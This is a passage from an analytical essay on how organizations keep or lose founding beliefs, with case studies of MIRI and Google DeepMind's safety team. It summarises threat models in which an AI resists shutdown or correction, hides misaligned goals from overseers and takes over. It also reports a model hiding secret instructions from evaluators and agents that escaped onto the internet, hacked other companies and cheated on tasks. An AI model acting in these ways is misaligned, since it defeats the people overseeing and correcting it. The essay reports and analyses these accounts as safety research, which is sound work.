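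The same number of resignations matters less in a bigger organization. If the same 46.25% of staff hold the view in an organization of 1,600, losing 20 of them lowers the share to 45.6%. OpenAI was already far larger than 160 people when a number of its safety researchers left in 2024, so their departures could have changed the company's average view only slightly, whatever the effect on its safety teams.

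The effect of a single wave of departures also fades in this model. If both 140-person groups double again from the same pool, the gap between them halves to 7 points, and after three doublings it is below 2. The group that lost believers would recover a little, because only 38.6% of its remaining staff agree with the founders, a lower share than among its recruits. Departures have a permanent effect if they change how the group hires or teaches. Suppose the 20 people who left had run the course for new staff, and without them the yearly rate of persuasion falls from 30% to 10%. Agreement in a group that doubles every year would then settle at 45% instead of 54%.

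The AI safety community calls the case in which doubters leave "evaporative cooling", after a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to explain why some cults seem to become more fervent after a prophecy fails. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance, in which someone who has given away all their property cannot bear to admit the mistake and so believes more strongly. Yudkowsky proposed that a group could become more fanatical simply because of who left. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by trapping it behind an energy barrier slightly higher than the atoms' average energy. Occasionally an unusually fast atom escapes with more than its share of the energy, so the rest are colder on average. Similarly, the relatively sceptical members of a cult leave first, and they had been restraining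 the others.

Suppose a group has ten members. Two put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, three at 50% and five at 90%, for an average of 62%. If the two most sceptical members leave, the average rises to 75%, even if nobody changes their mind. Yudkowsky also thought that the remaining members would grow more extreme because they would hear arguments from only one side, but this psychological claim needs evidence.

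The evidence in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* is anecdotal. One member of a flying-saucer cult left as soon as the saucer failed to land. Many followers of the novelist Ayn Rand left her movement after a scandal, and those who stayed were reportedly more devoted. Libertarians abandoned a mailing list where a few members kept insulting them, and the list moved to the left. A commenter later quoted a 2011 *Slate* article about other researchers' studies of failed prophecies. None of the groups responded with a new drive for converts, and most adjusted their beliefs only slightly. The studies tested the psychologist Leon Festinger's prediction about recruitment, so they don't refute Yudkowsky's mechanism. But if groups rarely become stronger after a failed prophecy, there is less for his mechanism to explain.

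O'Reilly, Caldwell and Barnett (1989) provide better evidence that misfits leave. Their study covered 79 people in 20 work units, with only about four respondents per unit. Members who differed more from the rest of their group in age and length of service were more likely to leave. But a 50-year-old among people in their twenties may leave for reasons that have nothing to do with belief.

Yudkowsky advised groups not to expel a dissenter until well after it seems justified, because once the most extreme dissenter is gone, someone with milder doubts becomes the odd one out. He also saw a danger in tolerating dissent for too long. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that a science makes real progress only after its members stop explaining the basics to outsiders. An AI safety group that debated at every meeting whether AI was dangerous at all would finish very little research.

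### Who gets hired

In the model, 40% of recruits agree with the founders no matter what the group is like. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave reasons to doubt this in the 1980s with his attraction-selection-attrition account. He argued that people apply to organizations whose members seem to be like them, organizations pick the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over time the staff become more alike in personality, interests and values.

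If Schneider is right, *h* depends on *m*. In the extreme case, recruits hold the founding view in the same proportion as current staff, and growth does not dilute it. A group in which 90% hold the view could grow a hundredfold and still have 90%. If the group also persuaded some of the others to adopt the view, the share would rise towards 100%.

Research on how people choose occupations and employers supports Schneider's starting point, that people do not join organizations at random. It is less clear whether his account covers beliefs about AI. A laboratory might spend decades attracting ambitious people who love hard technical problems but disagree completely about whether the systems they build could escape control. The founding threat model would then fade even though the staff still had similar personalities.

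In the economic model in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010), shared beliefs arise, often unintentionally, because managers screen applicants, employees choose bosses they agree with, and everyone then learns from projects the manager picked. The resulting culture survives turnover. It is stronger where the manager has firm convictions and employees make important decisions, and stronger among the more important employees. By this reasoning, an AI laboratory whose founder is convinced of loss-of-control risk should preserve that view best among its senior researchers, even while average support for it across all staff falls. Van den Steen also shows that success may produce a strong culture rather than result from one, so agreement among a thriving company's staff is poor evidence that their shared beliefs are true.

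J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll combined hiring, socialization and departures in one simulation in 1991. Each simulated member has a level of enculturation, meaning how far they have taken on the organization's culture. Growth and turnover determine how many people the organization hires, and its selectivity determines how well recruits fit on average and how much they vary. Members learn the culture from management and colleagues, but what they learn gradually decays. Some members leave because they fit badly and others for unrelated reasons. Harrison and Carroll's later book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, argues that researchers had concentrated on socialization and neglected the effects of entry, exit and growth.

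In *組織文化の組織内浸透に影響を与える要因*, a Japanese paper on what helps a culture spread within an organization, Takahashi (髙橋, 2021) reports that selective hiring and stronger teaching by management raised enculturation in Harrison and Carroll's 1991 simulation, while turnover made almost no difference. In the small model above, the founding view lost ten points to turnover. The results probably differ because people who fit badly left more often in Harrison and Carroll's simulation, whereas leavers in the small model were chosen at random.

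The 1991 model also treated selectivity and growth as unrelated, so a company could triple its staff and stay just as selective. Takahashi thought this unrealistic and rebuilt the simulation with individual job-seekers, recruiters and employees who meet one another. In this version, recruiters are more likely to accept someone who fits badly when the organization is growing faster. Average enculturation fell by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when growth rose from low to medium, and by about 2 more when it rose from medium to high. Takahashi acknowledges that this follows from how the model links growth to selectivity. The only additional finding is that teaching and departures did not cancel the effect.

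In Takahashi's version, higher turnover strengthened the culture, by about 3.5 points from low to medium turnover and 2 points from medium to high, because badly fitting employees left and recruiters had already begun to socialize their replacements. Turnover could instead weaken an AI safety group's culture if the people most attached to the founding view were the ones resigning. Takahashi did not base the settings on real firms, so the directions of these effects are more informative than their sizes.

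### Teaching newcomers quickly

A group that wants to keep its founding view as it grows can put more effort into teaching it. In Takahashi's simulation, raising management's teaching from low to medium increased enculturation by only about 2 points, while raising it from medium to high added about 7. At low levels of teaching, employees forgot roughly as much as they learned. Above a certain level, enough of them had absorbed the culture to pass it on to one another. If belief in a threat model spreads the same way, an introductory talk in the first week would have very little effect, while months of working beside people who hold that belief might have a large one.

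In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organization theorist James March found that teaching members quickly has a drawback. He simulated an organization of 50 people trying to understand a world with 30 independent features, each either 1 or −1. Each member believes 1 or −1 or has no opinion on each feature. The organization has a "code", a set of official beliefs, which starts with no opinion on any feature.

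In each period, a member who disagrees with the code on some feature adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁, the speed of socialization. The code also learns, but only from members who are right about more features than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code on a feature, the code's belief may change to match theirs. It stays the same with probability (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *p*₂ is how readily the code learns and *k* is the number of better-informed members who disagree with it on that feature minus the number who agree. With *p*₂ = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the belief has a one in eight chance of staying the same. Neither the members nor the code observes the world directly.

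Eventually all the members and the code share the same beliefs, some of them false. Those final beliefs were more accurate when members learned slowly from the code, and most accurate when the code also learned quickly from members. The code can improve only by adopting beliefs from members whose views differ from it, and quick socialization makes those members adopt the code's beliefs before it has learned anything from them.

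Organizations with a mix of fast and slow learners also did better than those where everyone learned at the average speed. Before the group reached agreement, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody has a personal reason to learn slowly. In an AI safety group, the slow learner might be a security engineer who still insists after two years that the founders have underrated misuse. Her colleagues may benefit from the argument she has to keep making.

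New recruits in March's simulation have random beliefs, so on average they know less than the people they replace. But moderate turnover improved the code when socialization was fast, because a few newcomers happened to be right where it was wrong. Turnover mattered most when the world was changing. March gave each feature a 2% chance of flipping in each period, so about three of the thirty changed every five periods. With no turnover, the code became more accurate for a while, then declined until it was no better than guessing, because everyone agreed by then and no member's beliefs could correct it. When one member in ten left in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate indefinitely.

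March adds that turnover brings in far fewer new beliefs if the organization recruits people whose beliefs are already close to the code. Hiring for agreement and teaching newcomers quickly are the two most obvious ways to preserve a founding threat model, and both make it harder for a group to notice that the model has gone out of date. A fall in the share of members who hold the founders' views may be a loss or an improvement, depending on whether the founders were right.

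March's result depends on the code learning from members who are better informed. Claims about loss of control are much harder to test than Zeiss's microscopes were, so an AI safety group may instead learn from its most senior or persuasive members. Slow socialization would still preserve disagreement, but that disagreement might not make the group's beliefs more accurate.

### What experienced recruits bring with them

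Recruits in March's model have random beliefs, and those in the small model either hold the founding view or don't. Real recruits have often spent years elsewhere. Individuals have sensitive periods too, usually when they start a first job or change to a very different one, and what they learn then can last.

Monica Higgins, in *Career Imprints* (2005), traced how managers who had worked at the medical supplies company Baxter went on to lead many young biotechnology firms and took Baxter's working methods with them. Pierre Azoulay, Christopher Liu and Toby Stuart found a similar pattern among young biomedical scientists, who were more likely to patent their own work later if their postdoctoral advisers held patents. They also found that the scientists had mostly chosen advisers for their field of research and location rather than for commercial reasons, so the scientists probably picked up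 the interest in patents afterwards.

In *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?*, an interview published by his business school, Tilcsik cites Damon Phillips's finding that lawyers who had trained at firms with more women among the partners later founded firms that promoted more women. By analogy, a researcher whose mentor considered talk of runaway AI unserious may keep that attitude in a group whose founders focus on that risk.

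The conditions under which people join can also have a lasting effect on them. Tilcsik (2012), in *Remembrance of Things Past*, studied two professional service firms and concluded that an early imprint helps or hurts later performance depending on how well it fits current conditions. People who joined in an unusually good or bad period learned habits that suited it, and on average these habits were less useful once business returned to normal. Good mentoring cannot fully prevent this, because the firm's fortunes still affect newcomers. An engineer who joins an AI company during a rushed product launch may learn to treat safety review as a formality to finish quickly, even if the induction course taught otherwise.

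It is unclear how much of this people take with them to a new employer. When he gave the interview, Tilcsik still considered it an open question whether people carry the imprints he had studied to a new organization. The research on lawyers, scientists and Baxter managers suggests that people do carry some imprints with them, at least those that concern ways of working.

If experienced recruits are harder to persuade, the small model overestimates the effect of socialization. Suppose half of the staff and half of the recruits are recent graduates, and the rest are experienced hires. Each year, 50% of the graduates who don't hold the founding view adopt it, compared with 10% of the experienced hires who don't. The average of the two rates is still 30%. At 20% growth, the share holding the view settles at 83% among graduates and 60% among experienced hires, or about 71% of the whole group instead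 of 76%. The overall share is lower because graduates adopt the view sooner, which leaves mostly experienced hires among those who still disagree.

### What the model leaves out

The model gives the chief executive and a summer hire equal weight. If five founders control the research budget, they can keep a group working on loss of control long after most of the staff have stopped worrying about it. An investor or a new chief executive who doesn't hold the founding view can also overrule a staff that mostly does. The share of believers is therefore a poor guide to what an organization will do unless the believers have a say in its decisions.

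In the model, members can only persuade each other towards the founding view. Takahashi made the same simplification, so meeting a less committed colleague never weakens anyone's attachment to the culture. In reality, a newcomer who knows how current systems work may persuade an older member to drop an argument formed before those systems existed. If 10% of those who hold the founding view give it up each year, the long-run share who hold it falls from 76% to 63% in the group growing at 20%.

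In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison simulated a group in which every member influences every other, and the strength of each connection changes with how culturally similar the two people are. If similar people come to listen to each other more, an AI safety group could split into two camps that hardly influence each other. An average risk estimate of 50% would then combine two settled opinions, and another year of discussion would not move either camp toward the middle.

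Beliefs may also change more abruptly than the formula implies. Cordes, Richerson and Schwesinger modelled cooperation in a growing firm and found that it deteriorates rapidly once the firm passes a critical size, which depends on how people learn from each other and on the limits of human cognition. Their model is about cooperation, but belief in a threat model could follow a similar pattern if people keep it mainly because they talk every day with others who hold it. The belief could then hold up well for years of growth and collapse when the group becomes too large for those conversations.

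New evidence can change many minds within a week. Suppose an AI system does something alarming enough to convince half of those in the 160-person group who don't share the founders' view. The share who hold it would rise from 46% to 73% with no hires or resignations, and a sufficiently reassuring result could lower it just as fast. If the news also persuades people outside the group, new recruits will be more likely to agree with the founders when they arrive, and further growth will dilute the view less.

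## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which stayed small

In the model of a growing group, a view hardly fades if the group expands slowly and most recruits already hold the view when they arrive. MIRI fits that description well. After a quarter of a century it had about 42 employees, according to Longterm Wiki, which credits the figure to ProPublica. MIRI named growth as one of its two main aims for 2018, but it wanted very particular people. In MIRI's 2024 mission and strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the institute often directed researchers and engineers to Redwood Research, another safety group, if they did not obviously fit MIRI's "far more unusual and constrained research niches". So if MIRI's view of the risk changed, an influx of mainstream researchers cannot be the reason.

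### A founding aim that lasted three years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By Bourgon's account, they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such a system friendly, he decided that the assumption was completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute had turned to the problem now called alignment, how to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.

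The records conflict on how complete this reversal was. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the mission on the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, also describes the early institute as aiming for safe AI and aware of the risks. The word "Friendly" seems inconsistent with a belief that intelligence alone would make a machine good, so Yudkowsky may have had doubts from the start, or MIRI may have simplified the story in retelling it. Because the tax forms give the same mission for the years before and after the change, they don't show that the institute changed its mind.

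MIRI therefore had no founding threat model in the strict sense. Its founders justified the institute by their hopes for AI, and only later did fear of AI become part of its case. Its lasting view dates from a later sensitive period, which began when a founder who had stayed changed his mind, without a merger or a new leader. The institute's small size presumably helped, because few staff or habits depended on the old aim.

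Parts of the original outlook survived. The same history reports that Yudkowsky's early "default scenario" was an AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent, and MIRI still expects a rapid ascent. It also still wants superintelligence eventually, and wrote in a footnote to its 2024 update that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed it. MIRI has kept the founders' belief that superintelligence will determine humanity's future, but since about 2003 it has expected the outcome to be bad.

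### How MIRI expects the catastrophe to happen

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025) is the fullest statement of the threat model. It has four steps, followed by a proposed remedy.

MIRI first argues that AI will not stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can enlarge a computer by connecting more processors, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and could play it better than any person within three days. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement speeds up the next. MIRI expects this to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war.

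Such a system would also pursue goals stubbornly. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plans whenever something blocks them. According to MIRI, solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so developers who want AI to finish long, difficult projects will get persistence along with competence. A persistent system would treat people who interfere with it as obstacles. It would resist being switched off or having its goal changed, because either would make it less likely to achieve its present goal.

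The goal would almost certainly be wrong. *Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a goal that remains safe when a very capable system pursues it, and *inner alignment* is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers the second more fundamental. Training rewards behaviour, and a system may behave well because of a different aim that happened to go along with good behaviour during training. For example, natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well, and it left their descendants with a taste for sugar and fat that stopped being a reliable guide to nutrition once people invented junk food. Tests would not expose the error, because a system too weak to take over has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough. Developers would therefore have to get the goal right in the first system capable of taking over.

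Finally, MIRI argues that the system would win. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. People might die even if the system did not hate them, because it had other uses for their air, water and sunlight, because they could build a rival system, or because waste heat from its machinery made the planet uninhabitable. MIRI also rejects the suggestion that a superintelligence would keep people alive to trade with them, noting that humans stopped keeping most working horses once they had cars.

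MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene. They propose a worldwide ban on superintelligence, starting with an "off switch", meaning the monitoring, legal powers and chains of command needed to shut down advanced AI projects.

### From mathematics to a public campaign

Between the reversal and this call for a ban, MIRI spent most of two decades looking for a technical solution. From about 2006 to 2012 it built a community of people who might work on the problem, partly through Yudkowsky's writing, which led to the forum LessWrong. In 2013 it took its present name and concentrated on agent foundations. An earlier mission statement on the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page is about developing "formal tools" to make general-purpose AI "safer and more reliable", and does not mention extinction or a ban.

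In 2017 MIRI's leaders began to think that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they started a second programme that involved much more engineering. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI also reported that its funding was good and that it was not asking for donations that winter. A further research push in 2020 and 2021 went no better. An employee discussing MIRI's 2025 fundraiser acknowledged that this push had produced essentially nothing, but still thought it had been the right bet.

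On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke, and declared it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment. Kraus (2025) opens *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the later book, with this episode.

MIRI turned to politics in 2023. Bourgon said this was because MIRI had lost more of its hope in a technical solution and because the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than anyone there had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main objective, and gave research lower priority than policy and communications. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI described the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

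The agent foundations researchers parted ways with MIRI the same year. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wondered how the researchers would support themselves, and whether an institute that wanted to ban research into machine intelligence should keep its name.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. By 2026, MIRI was saying on its About MIRI page that its efforts had failed to prevent the current emergency and that the only reasonable response was to stop AI development altogether until someone solves alignment. Soares would make exceptions for narrow systems, such as those used in cancer research or self-driving cars.

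Campaigning has changed how MIRI presents the threat. A draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), lists geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors alongside extinction from misaligned AI, so governments that doubt one danger may sign because of another. MIRI's advertising campaign of November 2026, by contrast, left out most of the argument. In a LessWrong post, *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) complained that the campaign's video never defined superintelligence or explained why it would kill anyone. A viewer could come to share MIRI's alarm without learning its threat model.

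### More confident about what?

MIRI's public statements became gloomier. In 2020 Soares was still looking for plans that might "have a shot at working". By December 2024 MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research (MIRI, 2024). Currier (2025) quotes a *New York Times* reporter who recalls that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5%.

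These figures combine several beliefs, and only some of them need to have changed. Suppose that in 2015 someone saw a 60% chance that companies would build superintelligence within their lifetime, a 50% chance that alignment would still be unsolved when they did, and a 95% chance that everyone would then die. The product is 28.5%. If faster progress in AI and slow progress in alignment raise the first two figures to 95%, the product rises to about 86%, even though the person's view of what a misaligned superintelligence would do hasn't changed. MIRI's leaders likewise cite AI arriving sooner and alignment research failing, neither of which is a new argument about how the catastrophe would unfold.

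The trend has not gone in only one direction. The 2024 update described the situation as "a little less bleak" than a year earlier because public debate had changed. Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Soares put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50% and said he did not think it inevitable. This milder-sounding estimate is compatible with "upward of 90%" because the higher figure assumes that governments do nothing and has no deadline.

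MIRI's staff disagree with one another, mostly about timing and strategy, but none of the disagreements below is about whether a misaligned superintelligence would be lethal. In an autumn 2023 poll that most of its researchers answered, the median forecast was that human-level general AI would take nine years, but one person expected 52. The 2024 update included a dissenting footnote in favor of keeping a substantial focus on research, hiring more people for experimental work and trying to influence the AI companies directly. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should find ways to make themselves more intelligent before attempting alignment, though Bourgon noted that others at MIRI have different levels of hope about this.

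### The dispute over language models

Critics object that MIRI formed its view before language models existed and never revised it to account for them. In an essay that a reader reposted with notes as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu treated the 2025 book as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom and called that case unfalsifiable. This is a serious charge because if a theory fits every possible observation, no observation is a reason to believe it.

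The expectation of a very rapid ascent to superintelligence is most open to this objection, since it goes back to Yudkowsky's earliest scenario. MIRI's "first critical try" is most frightening if researchers have little time to practise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's *The Problem* argued that the whole case depends on a rapid ascent. If researchers had three years to work with systems of roughly human ability before any became superintelligent, they could study those systems and perhaps get useful work out of them, and the likelihood of a takeover would be much harder to judge.

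Language models also seem encouraging for outer alignment, because a chatbot trained on human writing can describe what people value reasonably well without anyone having to specify those values for it. MIRI correctly responds that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. This moves the dispute to inner alignment, where the evidence is harder to interpret.

MIRI's broader reply is that the core argument never depended on the type of system. This is true of most of the steps. Stockfish is nothing like a chatbot, and the claims about persistence and about the outcome of a conflict would apply to any sufficiently capable machine. But the claim that the goals will be wrong does depend on the type of system. When the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares for the basic argument, he began with the fact that today's AIs are "grown rather than crafted", and MIRI itself expects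 that AI could in principle be built without this defect. In May 2026 MIRI (2026) predicted catastrophe from superhuman AI built "using present methods". The conclusion therefore depends partly on what those methods produce, and critics can reasonably ask what language models show about it.

MIRI has rewritten this step for language models. *The Problem* cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training and the model hid them from its evaluators. But it also says that no amount of testing in artificial settings could show that a superintelligence was friendly. This uneven treatment of test results is partly justified, because deceptive and honest systems would both behave well in a test they expected to pass. But if misbehaviour by weak systems is evidence for MIRI's view, good behaviour in the same tests must be at least slight evidence against it.

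The claim about persistence is easier to test. *The Problem* observes that ChatGPT was bad at long projects and did not seem particularly goal-oriented, and predicts that AI systems will become more goal-oriented as they get better at such projects. By 2025, AI agents could do software tasks that take a programmer hours. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, report that in 2026 agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet, hacked other companies, and coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This is close to what MIRI's account predicts. A fair test would also count agents that work for hours and then accept correction or stop when told to, since they are evidence against that account.

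Nearly every technical development since 2003 has made MIRI more pessimistic, but this is only weak evidence of a closed mind. Someone who already puts the risk at 90% and reasons correctly should expect mostly small increases and an occasional large fall. For example, if a result has a 90% chance of raising the estimate to 95% and a 10% chance of cutting it to 45%, the average is still 90%. Stronger evidence would be MIRI keeping its estimate unchanged after a result that it had agreed in advance should cut it sharply.

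### Isolation or events

MIRI had some of the conditions in which a view might harden without new evidence. Bourgon described its members as people who share "a loose set of intuitions" about the problem, so applicants who lacked those intuitions had little reason to join. In March 2020 MIRI moved much of its work to more rural areas because of the pandemic, and its leaders gave up on their main research programme the same year. But over the next two years it published long dialogues with outside researchers, which an insular group would be less likely to do.

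Evaporative cooling, the loss of doubters, is a poor explanation here. The best-known departures, by the agent foundations researchers, followed a change of strategy, and the disagreement in the footnote was among people who accepted that AI was dangerous. MIRI seems to have had few doubters to lose. Its recruitment since the turn to politics may narrow opinion further, because people who apply to a group with the stated objective of shutting down frontier AI have probably already accepted its argument.

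Events must explain part of the increased alarm, because people with no connection to MIRI became more alarmed too. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2024 that he thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%.

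Events do not explain why MIRI is so much more pessimistic than almost everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reviewer, wrote in *Book Review* that the book's thesis was probably true but that he was less confident of it than its authors. The gap also predates the evidence people now argue about. In Rob Bensinger's small 2021 survey, conducted more than a year before ChatGPT, MIRI respondents were already far more pessimistic than those from OpenAI.

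## Google DeepMind's safety team inside a large company

Unlike MIRI, which stayed small and independent, Google DeepMind's few dozen safety researchers work inside a company that builds the kind of system they worry about. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The safety team has repeatedly published accounts of how it expects a catastrophe to happen, so readers can compare its views over time.

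### What Legg wrote before there was a team

Legg wrote near the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and even bring great prosperity. Three years later, in a question-and-answer post on LessWrong, he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said nobody had a good estimate. He thought if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, it would do so efficiently.

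Legg describes the system and the outcome but explains little about the steps between them, such as why a machine would make that decision, so his account is barely a threat model. His range is also so wide that almost any later estimate from the company would fit inside it.

Rohin Shah, who leads the safety team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that safety was one of Hassabis's reasons for founding DeepMind. Shah joined years later, so this is the company's account of itself, but the team has a good argument for it. The founders had little to gain from pretending to care about safety in 2010, when hardly anyone outside MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked on the problem and a start-up that talked about it risked looking foolish. The argument doesn't apply to later years, when concern about safety could help a company recruit staff and deal with regulators.

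### The purchase and the merger

When Google bought DeepMind, the press reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's technology. Hassabis has said that Google also agreed to keep DeepMind's work out of military use. Google never publicly named the board's members, and in 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had failed in a long attempt to win more legal independence. These conditions look like an attempt to protect the founders' views during a sensitive period, but whether they had any effect depended on Google. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying from inside the safety team to stop Google's AI deal with the Pentagon, which Google went on to sign.

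In 2016, after Google had bought the company, DeepMind formed a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Google funded the team from the start, so the acquisition set the conditions of its founding rather than disrupting an existing group.

The second sensitive period was in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. The combined company was to build Gemini, Google's main family of models. DeepMind's two alignment teams became one, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. It was part of a larger organization led by Anca Dragan, alongside a separate group responsible for the safety of current Gemini models. Legg remained its executive sponsor.

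After the merger, the team also had to write rules for people outside it. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, covers dangerous capabilities in models that many parts of Google deploy. The early work was mainly about misuse. A later version added a section on misalignment, a first for any company according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). The team's threat model thus became part of a much larger company's rules. At Zeiss, formal rules recorded what people already did, whereas many of the Google staff now working under the framework may never have thought about misaligned AI. The team acknowledged in 2024 that the framework contained no firm commitments, because the science was too young.

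Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis stepped aside in August 2026 to concentrate on science. Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of the company's leaders, promised that the mission to build AI responsibly would not change, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He added that his "primary focus" was delivering the plans for Gemini.

### The 2022 threat model

Shah divided a threat model into two parts in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides giving his personal views. A *development model* describes how people will build AGI, and a *risk model* describes how AGI then leads to catastrophe. Shah argued that both parts must be about the same kind of system, since otherwise a solution might not apply to anything people build. He thought the field had no compelling examples yet.

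In 2022, Kenton, Shah and colleagues on DeepMind's safety team reviewed published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Their *Threat Model Literature Review* sorted these accounts by technical cause and by the path to disaster. A companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, set out what some of the team agreed on.

In their development model, companies reach AGI with few further breakthroughs, by scaling up large neural networks and then training them on human feedback. The risk model begins with two faults in that training. One is *specification gaming*, in which a system finds a way to earn reward that its designers did not intend. The other is *goal misgeneralization*, the inner-alignment failure that MIRI illustrates with people's taste for sugar. Together, these faults produce a system that seeks power to pursue its own aims and hides this from its overseers.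 Researchers can't read the system's reasoning well enough to detect the deception, and the people with authority over AI don't understand the warning signs or don't act on them.

This is far more specific than anything Legg had published, and most of the steps also appear in MIRI's account. A poll from the same summer shows the difference between the two groups more clearly. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (Krakovna et al., 2022) reports the anonymous reactions of eight members of the alignment team. They agreed most with nine of the arguments, disagreed most with four, and were most divided over sixteen.

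| Argument on the list | Response of the eight | A comment from the team |
|---|---|---|
| Human ability is no ceiling for AI | Most agreement | This does not mean progress will be sudden |
| A misaligned superintelligence could easily take over | Most agreement | Much depends on how intelligent it has to be |
| Training a system towards a goal does not give it that goal | Most agreement | Too strongly worded, though the right goal won't come for free |
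| A system that pursues goals will not naturally accept correction | Most agreement | Developers may be able to avoid building such single-minded systems |
| The world cannot simply decide not to build AGI | Split | Cooperation among Western laboratories might buy time |
| Abilities will carry over to new situations better than alignment does | Split | People manage to extend their values, so an AI might too |
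| No plan that humans can check is powerful enough to save the world | Split | Checking a plan is easier than producing one |
| Someone must use AI for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AGI | Most disagreement | Better regulation would be a better use of an AGI |
| Humanity has no plan | Most disagreement | Many worlds that survive may not have had one |

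The eight mostly accepted that a superintelligent system with the wrong aims would be lethal and that training could produce such aims. They disagreed about whether anyone could prevent this, and several rejected the idea that prevention depends on one small group taking dramatic action. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that people often agreed with an argument as stated but thought it less serious than Yudkowsky did, and wished they had asked for separate ratings of agreement and seriousness. So a group can share nearly all of MIRI's threat model and still be much less afraid.

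The eight people who answered the poll were about a third of the 20 to 25 then working on the two alignment teams, and they may have been the ones who cared most about the list. Commenting later on the results, Krakovna guessed that opinion on the team had stayed roughly the same or moved slightly towards disagreement, but she had not run the poll again. She also said that language models seemed surprisingly unlikely, given their level of ability, to pursue goals by whatever means worked.

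### From one threat to four

The team's most complete statement is the 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Its four areas of risk are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Harm counts as misalignment if the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend, and as a mistake if the AI does not know it is causing harm. Structural risks come from many people and systems interacting, with none individually at fault. The paper proposes technical measures only for misuse and misalignment. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in the company's announcement of the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, that AGI could arrive "within the coming years". Legg was one of the four people who signed the announcement.

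The 2025 paper keeps the core of the team's older view. In a job advertisement of May 2022, the team described the failure it wanted to prevent as an AI system knowingly acting against its designers' wishes, and the paper defines misalignment in almost exactly the same way. The proposed defences also follow from the 2022 account. Better supervision during training is meant to keep the model from acquiring the wrong aims. If that fails, monitoring and limits on access should contain the model, much as a company guards against a dishonest employee.

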